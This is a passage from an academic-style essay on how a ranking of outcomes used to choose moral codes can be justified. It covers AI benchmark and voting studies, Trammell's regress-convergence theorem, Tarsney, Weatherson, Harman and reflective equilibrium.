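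In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on medical dilemmas under different sets of written rules and scored the answers from 0 to 2 on autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Whoever deploys a model names one of these principles as the priority and doesn't have to rank the others. The method discards any set of rules that lowers the model's score on any principle by more than 0.1 compared with its score without added rules, then picks the remaining set that scores highest on the priority. For a model called Phi-4, rules from the American Medical Association score highest on autonomy, by 1.79 to 1.77, while rules from the World Health Organization score highest on justice, by 1.62 to 1.52. Two hospitals with the same model and test results could therefore choose different rules if their priorities differed.

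Rules can also be ranked by how well they match labelled examples. The method in *MAC* (2026) keeps a revision only if the revised rules match the labels better.

The winner may change with the agents even when the ranking stays the same. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, modelled teams of AI agents on seven historical governments and compared how well they completed tasks. A structure based on Tang dynasty China came first with one language model, at 88.2%, and last with another, at 27.2%. This variation comes from $f$, and more testing can reveal it.

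### Letting the players vote

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used players' votes as the objective because they didn't want to choose one themselves. In each round, four players received money, often in unequal amounts, and each decided how much to put into a fund that grew by 60%. A redistribution rule then divided the fund among them. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate real ones, and an AI system to find the rule that would win the most simulated votes.

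New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred. The AI's rule got 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against a libertarian rule that paid people in proportion to the amount they put in, and only 54.5% against a rule that paid them according to the fraction of their own money they put in. Like Mill's competent judges, these voters had tried both options, but only for a few minutes.

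Because the players voted, the researchers did not have to choose between equality and liberty, but they still decided that every player's vote would count the same. In the unequal groups, three poorer players could outvote a richer one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority could use the method against a minority, and suggest adding protections to the objective. Someone would then have to decide which protections to add and how much weight to give them.

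Niranjani and colleagues also let AI agents vote on their own rules. In the public goods game, these rules scored 0.380, compared with 0.470 for evolved rules. The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half. The evolved rules still required full contributions and came last, at 0.477, while agents voting in the new conditions scored 0.536. This shows an advantage of letting agents respond to their circumstances, but the comparison still uses the researchers' score, which the agents might not have chosen to measure their own success.

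Agents' votes can also depend heavily on how someone presents the choice. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied five agents sharing a fishery that could no longer feed them all. They often proposed laws to expel a member and then voted them down. In a controlled test, agents approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Those are different proposals, so some of the gap may be reasonable. But in another test, adding one sentence without changing the law could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A ranking of outcomes based on such votes would depend largely on the ballot's wording.

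## Whether the ranking itself can be justified

Every method of choosing a moral code by its outcome has needed a standard from somewhere else. Hooker needed a weight for the worst off, people combining several codes needed an exchange rate, and the grid-world researchers needed a formula. We can ask what justifies such a standard, and then what justifies any reason given for it. This chain of reasons can continue forever, stop at a reason that has no further justification, or loop back so that the reasons support one another.

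Sextus Empiricus thought all three failed, which is the core of the problem of the criterion. Philosophers have since defended each as an account of knowledge, under the names infinitism, foundationalism and coherentism. Each also has a version that applies to moral standards.

### Rules for choosing rules, without end

In the three-code example, the Equality world scores 0 in Liberty's row and 10 in Equality's row. Suppose the two rows share a unit, and a society that takes both codes seriously wants a single value for adopting Equality. One rule gives 60% of the weight to Liberty's score and 40% to Equality's, for a value of 4. Another reverses the weights, for a value of 6. People who can't choose between these rules need a higher rule for combining the 4 and the 6. If they again can't choose between the same two weightings, they get 4.8 and 5.2, and then 4.96 and 5.04 at the next level.

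If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two values at level $k$, then

$$b_{k+1} - a_{k+1} = (0.4a_k + 0.6b_k) - (0.6a_k + 0.4b_k) = 0.2\,(b_k - a_k)$$

Each gap is a fifth of the one before, so both values approach 5. The process has a definite answer without anyone deciding which weighting is right.

The economist Philip Trammell proved that this happens quite generally, a result that Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), considers the most promising attempt to end the regress by convergence. Trammell's theorem has these conditions:

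- The person takes only finitely many rules seriously.
- Every rule always gives an answer, and all the answers are numbers on one scale.
- Every rule is compromising, which means that it puts an option's value strictly between the lowest and highest values from the level below, unless those are equal.
- Small changes in the values a rule receives make only small changes in the value it gives.
- The same rule is correct at every level, although the person doesn't know which one it is.

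Compromise narrows the range of values at each level, but the range could keep narrowing without ever reaching a single value. If the rules became more one-sided at each level, 0 and 10 might become 1.5 and 8.5, then 2.25 and 7.75, and approach 3 and 7. The last two conditions prevent this. Trammell's second theorem drops those conditions and continues past all the finite levels. People left with 3 and 7 would then need a rule for combining those, and so on until only one value remained.

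We can prove what the limit is without working through infinitely many levels. In the example, the average of the two values is 5 at every level and the gap between them shrinks, so the limit must be 5. Trammell describes a gamble whose value approaches exactly one third. At every level she reached, someone comparing it with a guaranteed one third would find one rule favouring the gamble and another opposing it, yet she could prove that the two options were equally good.

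The conditions exclude some well-known rules. As Tarsney points out, My Favourite Theory isn't compromising, since it would return either the 0 or the 10 unchanged, and My Favourite Option doesn't seem to produce the right kind of numbers. He also thinks an ideal reasoner should probably take infinitely many rules seriously.

Uncompromising rules can have a large effect even when people give them little credence. Suppose you are 99% sure that an act is worth 1 and 1% sure that it is worth 0. At every level, you give 99% credence to a rule that takes the average and 1% to a pessimistic rule that takes the lowest possible value. The act is then worth 0.99 at the first level, 0.9801 at the second and about 0.00004 at the thousandth. The values converge on 0, so you would have to prefer an act certain to be worth 0.0001. If you also give some credence to an optimistic rule that takes the highest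 possible value, the range never narrows. Trammell calls such rules "stubborn" and admits that he can't fully rule them out. They are common in disputes about moral codes, where a convinced libertarian may refuse at every level to let comfort count against freedom.

### What convergence proves

Even when the values converge, the limit depends on which higher rules people take seriously. If the society had been torn between weightings of 90/10 and 60/40, both of which favour Liberty, the first two values would have been 1 and 4, the next two 1.3 and 2.2, and the limit about 1.43. So if two societies disagreed about Equality in the same way, one could converge on 5 and the other on 1.43 because they had different opinions about rules. Those opinions might have no better basis than an old libertarian constitution.

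Each limit is what a society's opinions imply, which doesn't make it correct. Trammell was answering critics who thought that people uncertain at every level could never be guided by norms, and he shows that under his conditions they can be. But the fact that a society's opinions about rules converge doesn't give an egalitarian a reason to accept them.

The process doesn't solve the exchange-rate problem either. If we apply the original two weightings to Liberty's and Equality's scores for all three worlds, the limits are 15 for the Liberty world, 11.5 for the Welfare world and 5 for the Equality world. If we divide Liberty's row by ten, the limits become 1.5, 4.3 and 5, and the Equality world wins. Higher rules can't correct this, because they work with numbers that someone has already put on a scale. If the codes supplied only orderings, there would be nothing to average, and people would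 again have to choose a voting rule.

Trammell assumes there is one scale. He argues that, for a man with a bad back, seeing a slightly less competent doctor is closer in value to seeing the best doctor than to staying at home. That is plausible for one person's view of his own options, but it doesn't show how to compare a point of freedom in one code with a point of equality in another.

In practice, people stop looking for higher rules when they stop feeling unsure. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli distinguishes feeling unsure from the mild doubt he has about anything he wouldn't bet his life on. He has only mild doubt about the strings of a guitar, so he can play a chord without thinking about them, but he has to think when he plays a banjo. People need rules only for the doubts they feel, and those doubts eventually run out.

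Sepielli doesn't think this solves the moral problem. If a doctor isn't sure whether a medicine is safe for your child, she is just as reckless if she prescribes it after a song on the hospital radio gives her a rush of confidence. He concludes that higher rules postpone recklessness but don't eliminate it. It is still better to consider several rules before acting, since a person can then give some weight to each one she finds plausible.

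### A norm that binds people who reject it

Tarsney argues that at least one norm must apply to people whatever they believe about it. Suppose instead that a norm applies to someone only if she is certain of it, or if a higher norm that applies to her lets her act on it despite her doubts. A reasonable person has some doubt at every level, so no norm would apply to her. An act is permissible only if some norm that applies to her permits it, so no act would be permissible for her, even doing nothing, which is absurd.

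He adds a simpler argument. Suppose rationality could require you to do something only if you thought it at least 50% likely that you were required to do it. Someone who was 47% sure that she was required to do something could then infer from her own doubt that she certainly wasn't. Nobody should be able to reach certainty that way. Any general theory of what is rational will also apply to people who think the theory is false.

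These are good arguments that such a norm exists, but they don't show which norm it is. Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that you should do what you believe you have most reason to do. For cases where you are unsure what that is, he uses the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, though he allows that another rule for handling risk might be better.

The principle takes account of people's doubts about what matters but not their doubts about rationality. Consider a woman who thinks it 51% likely that adopting Liberty would be slightly better than adopting Welfare, and 49% likely that it would be a disaster. She also believes that the rational thing is to follow her favourite theory. On Tarsney's view, she should still adopt Welfare, because her beliefs about what matters favour it on balance and her belief about rationality gives her no further reason to adopt Liberty.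 This stops the regress at the second level, but the principle then can't guide people who doubt it.

In an earlier version of *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney (2019) compares this with a story by Lewis Carroll. Achilles shows a tortoise two premises and the conclusion that follows from them. The tortoise accepts the premises but asks Achilles to add a third, that the first two imply the conclusion. It then makes the same request about the longer list, so Achilles never gets to the conclusion. Many philosophers conclude that we have to use some rules of reasoning instead of adding them to the premises. The enkratic principle might be a rule of this kind for decisions.

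Tarsney notes that the parallel is imperfect because the tortoise never doubts the rule. The story is even less useful for defending an outcome ranking, because egalitarians can argue well without Liberty's row, while nobody can argue without drawing conclusions from premises.

The earlier version also discusses how the regress could start again, since people may be unsure about the exchange rates between theories. Tarsney tentatively proposes adopting the universal scale of choiceworthiness that MacAskill and colleagues suggest, and averaging over the possible exchange rates.

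The result can depend on how we describe the doubt. Suppose someone gives the three codes equal credence and thinks it equally likely that Liberty's scores should count in full or at a tenth of their face value. On average, they count at 0.55 of their face value, which gives totals of 20.5 for the Liberty world, 20.8 for the Welfare world and 16 for the Equality world, so she should adopt Welfare.

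She could describe the same doubt about the exchange rate by leaving Liberty's row unchanged and multiplying the other two rows by either 1 or 10. The average multiplier is then 5.5, and the totals are 52, 82 and 88, so she should adopt Equality. To choose between these descriptions, she has to know which rows stay fixed on the universal scale when the exchange rate changes, and the codes don't contain this information. Tarsney said he wasn't entirely sure of his answer, which seems a good reason for caution.

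Tarsney's principle rests on one norm, openly accepted without further proof, but that norm doesn't settle whether freedom matters more than comfort. A libertarian and an egalitarian could both follow it perfectly and adopt different codes. Accepting the norm stops the regress of rules but leaves most of the dispute about the outcome ranking unresolved.

### Moral norms that bind whatever anyone believes

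Weatherson and Harman think that ordinary moral norms have this binding force, so no special rule about moral uncertainty is needed. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) starts with Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and isn't quite sure whether an unmarked bottle contains syrup or arsenic. She obviously shouldn't use it. Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu, has studied the arguments and concluded that eating meat is permissible. In the story she is right, but she still has some doubt.

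Weatherson thinks Carla should play safe but Martha need not, because Carla risks killing people she knows matter, while Martha knows exactly what will happen to the cow and doubts only how much it matters. He holds that a mere chance that an act is wrong should not change what Martha does.

One of Weatherson's arguments is against the rule that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when an alternative is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is certain of this rule, certain that eating tofu is permissible, and almost certain that eating steak is. The rule implies that eating steak is wrong, so she ought to be certain that it is, even though she started with only a slight doubt about a hard question. This is a strong objection to that rule, but other rules avoid it, such as one that calls the risky choice irrational instead of wrong. He rejects those for other reasons, including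 his complaint about people who care about doing right as such.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to a conservative speaker and is now 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. He hasn't changed his mind about any facts, such as how well women drive. Suppose breaking the promise would be a wrong of size 10 if his old views are correct, and teaching her would be a wrong of size 200 if the speaker is correct. The expected wrong is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if he refuses and 0.1 × 200 = 20 if he teaches her, so if he should minimize expected wrong, he should refuse. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent it if he didn't.

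Her main argument is about blame. If people's moral beliefs determined what they should do, someone certain of a false morality would be blameless for acting on it. But a member of the Mafia who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people is to blame when he kills them, because he knows what he is doing, unlike a wife who gives her husband poison with every reason to think it is medicine.

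Sepielli (2017) replies that defenders of moral uncertainty can use the probabilities that the evidence supports, rather than how sure a person feels. This helps with Bob's case if a few speeches are poor evidence, but it helps less with someone whose whole education has given him bad arguments for a false morality and no good arguments against it.

Another reply, which Tarsney takes from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski, is that ignoring moral uncertainty can lead you to choose an option you correctly know to be worse. In one example, you may accept or refuse a sealed box that is equally likely to contain a red object or a blue one. You are evenly split between two moral theories. On one, accepting the red object is worth 1 and accepting the blue one −2, and on the other the values are reversed. Accepting the box therefore has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, while refusing it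 has a value of 0.

Now suppose you know that whoever packed the box knew the true theory and chose the object it favours. Accepting the box is then certain to be worth 1. But if your beliefs about which theory is true don't count, you should refuse it, because each theory gives the box an expected value of −0.5. Tarsney finds this objection close to decisive. It does seem to show that moral uncertainty sometimes matters. But the case depends on an unusual link between the facts and the moral truth, so it doesn't show that Martha should order the tofu.

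Weatherson and Harman openly accept a master code and don't require anyone to prove it to an opponent. Their position avoids both circularity and regress, but a libertarian and an egalitarian can both agree with it and still disagree about which standard is correct.

Declaring that a judgement binds everyone isn't enough to make it a good stopping point. The wrongness of slavery is a reasonable place to stop, as a particularist would say, because most people are very sure of it. Hardly anyone is that sure whether the weight for the worst off in Hooker's example should be 1.4 or 1.5.

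### Judgements that correct one another

In reflective equilibrium, the method behind Hooker's appeal to convictions, people revise their judgements about outcomes and the principles of a code in light of each other, and treat none of them as final. Suppose a woman ranks outcomes by total well-being. By her ranking, the best code lets a town force ten people to work for everyone else. Each of the ten loses 20 units of well-being and each of the other 1,000 gains 1, so the total rises by 800. She is more confident that forcing them is wrong than that only totals matter, so she gives extra weight to the losses of those who do worst. To reject the code, she has to multiply the ten people's losses by more than 5.

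She then thinks about a road that would make one person lose 20 units and 90 people gain 1 unit each. She has always thought such roads acceptable, but with a weight above 5, the loss counts for more than 100 and the road is unacceptable. The road is acceptable only with a weight below 4.5, so no weight both allows the road and rules out the forced labour. She could change her mind about roads. Or she could decide that forcing people is bad in itself, whatever they lose by it, and add that to her ranking. This addition would also affect how she compares the Liberty and Equality worlds.

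One objection is that prejudices can support one another too. A slaveholder may believe that enslaved people are content, that freedom would harm them, and that those who run away are ungrateful. These beliefs fit together, and making them fit better could make him more confident in all of them.

Levy (2008), in *How Not to Argue for Rule-Consequentialism*, raises this kind of worry about narrow reflective equilibrium, a method that adjusts moral principles and moral judgements only to each other. The method starts from conventional morality and is meant to change it as little as possible, so it tends to be conservative. Its results also depend heavily on where we start. Levy takes seriously Alasdair MacIntyre's view that modern moral opinions are fragments of incompatible traditions. If that view is right, starting from different fragments would lead to different theories.

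Levy also doubts that we could recognise the theory that fits our judgements best. Every theory implies a huge number of verdicts, and philosophers with opposing theories have each claimed the best fit after looking at a handful of examples. Even a perfect fit might only describe our moral sense more tidily. For instance, common-sense morality says that we owe more to people the closer they are to us. By that pattern we should owe the most to ourselves, yet common sense disapproves of too much concern for oneself. Narrow reflective equilibrium can keep this feature or remove it, but it can't explain its point.

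Wide reflective equilibrium also includes any other beliefs that bear on morality, such as beliefs about history, psychology and what persons are. A woman may find that her belief that wives should obey their husbands comes from a religion she no longer accepts, or from men's efforts to keep control, which gives her a reason to stop relying on it. Levy warns that such arguments need care, since a belief with a bad origin may still be true. The slaveholder who claims that slaves are contented would have to explain why so many risk their lives to escape. He might give up his view, or say instead that their contentment never mattered.

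Hooker thought these wider considerations were compatible with too many moral theories to help choose between them. According to Levy, Hooker uses a few of them anyway, such as the requirement that a theory justify our judgements impartially, so his method falls between the narrow and wide forms. But Levy argues that nearly every theory philosophers take seriously can meet this requirement in some way, so it gives little reason to prefer rule-consequentialism.

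Levy also suggests that the wide method could support a set of principles by showing that teaching them would produce the most value. That might be a good reason to teach them, but it relies on a ranking of outcomes, so it can't help justify that ranking.

### More than one stable set

Even the wide method may leave several stable sets of beliefs. A libertarian and an egalitarian could both study history and psychology, remove every inconsistency they find, and still disagree about how bad coercion is. One reply is that more evidence or argument would lead them to agree. This may be true, but people can say it about any disagreement, however long it lasts.

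A better reply is that several sets can be acceptable without every set being acceptable. None of the three codes could fit with a judgement that the Ruin world is best. The forced-labour example also shows that people can discover conflicts in their own views without an opponent pointing them out. If people with different upbringings reached the same conclusion after working through such conflicts, their agreement would be some evidence for that conclusion. Their continued disagreement gives each of them a reason to be less confident.

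Levy doubts that rational people will converge, and suggests that we instead use the wide method to set out several possible purposes for morality and show what each would commit us to. He thinks accepting a general moral theory involves a conversion, in which a person comes to see morality as having a purpose that she finds authoritative and revises some of her judgements to match. He argues that such theories don't simply summarise what we already think, citing psychological research that found little utilitarian or Kantian thinking among American adults.

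This is a believable account of how people come to accept moral theories. But people can convert in either direction, and a new libertarian may find her theory as authoritative as a new egalitarian finds his. A conversion can explain why someone uses a ranking without giving anyone else a reason to use it.

### When a circle can reveal a mistake

People check their senses by using them. Someone who doubts her eyes can look again, touch the object, or ask a friend, but even then she has to hear the answer. If circular justification were always worthless, nobody could have good reason to trust perception.

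These checks are useful because they sometimes fail. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and such conflicts helped people learn when not to trust their eyes. Measuring a ruler against itself is useless because the result would be the same however inaccurate the ruler was. Tests of moral codes also differ in how easily a code can fail them. The code that defined the best world as the one where most people followed it could hardly fail its own test. Welfare's supporters, however, used their own ranking and learned that they should live by Equality.

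It also matters whether the judgements that agree are independent. Imagine two witnesses answering a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand. Each is right 80% of the time. If they answer independently and agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

If one witness only repeats the other, the probability stays at 0.8. If each is right only 30% of the time, their independent agreement lowers the probability from 0.3 to about 0.16. Independent agreement therefore raises the probability only when the witnesses are better than chance.

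The slaveholder's judgements are like the repeated testimony, because he learned them all from the same people, who gained from his believing them. Migrants who had moved in both directions between the Contentment and Striving worlds and still agreed about which was better would be more like independent witnesses.

The comparison with perception is limited because we have better evidence that our eyes are reliable than that our moral judgements are. Someone who misjudges the height of a step will trip, but someone who gives too little weight to other people's freedom may prosper and never notice the mistake, so a coherent but mistaken morality can last for centuries.

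Moral beliefs still face some outside checks. Many depend on factual claims that can turn out to be false, and people who suffer under a code can describe what it does to them. Slaveholders protected their views partly by refusing to believe what enslaved people said. Circular reasoning is vicious when its defenders dismiss every objection merely because it conflicts with what they already believe. If the supporters of Liberty and Equality were prepared to change their minds and have listened to people who lived under both codes, their reasoning need not be vicious, even if they still rank the worlds differently.
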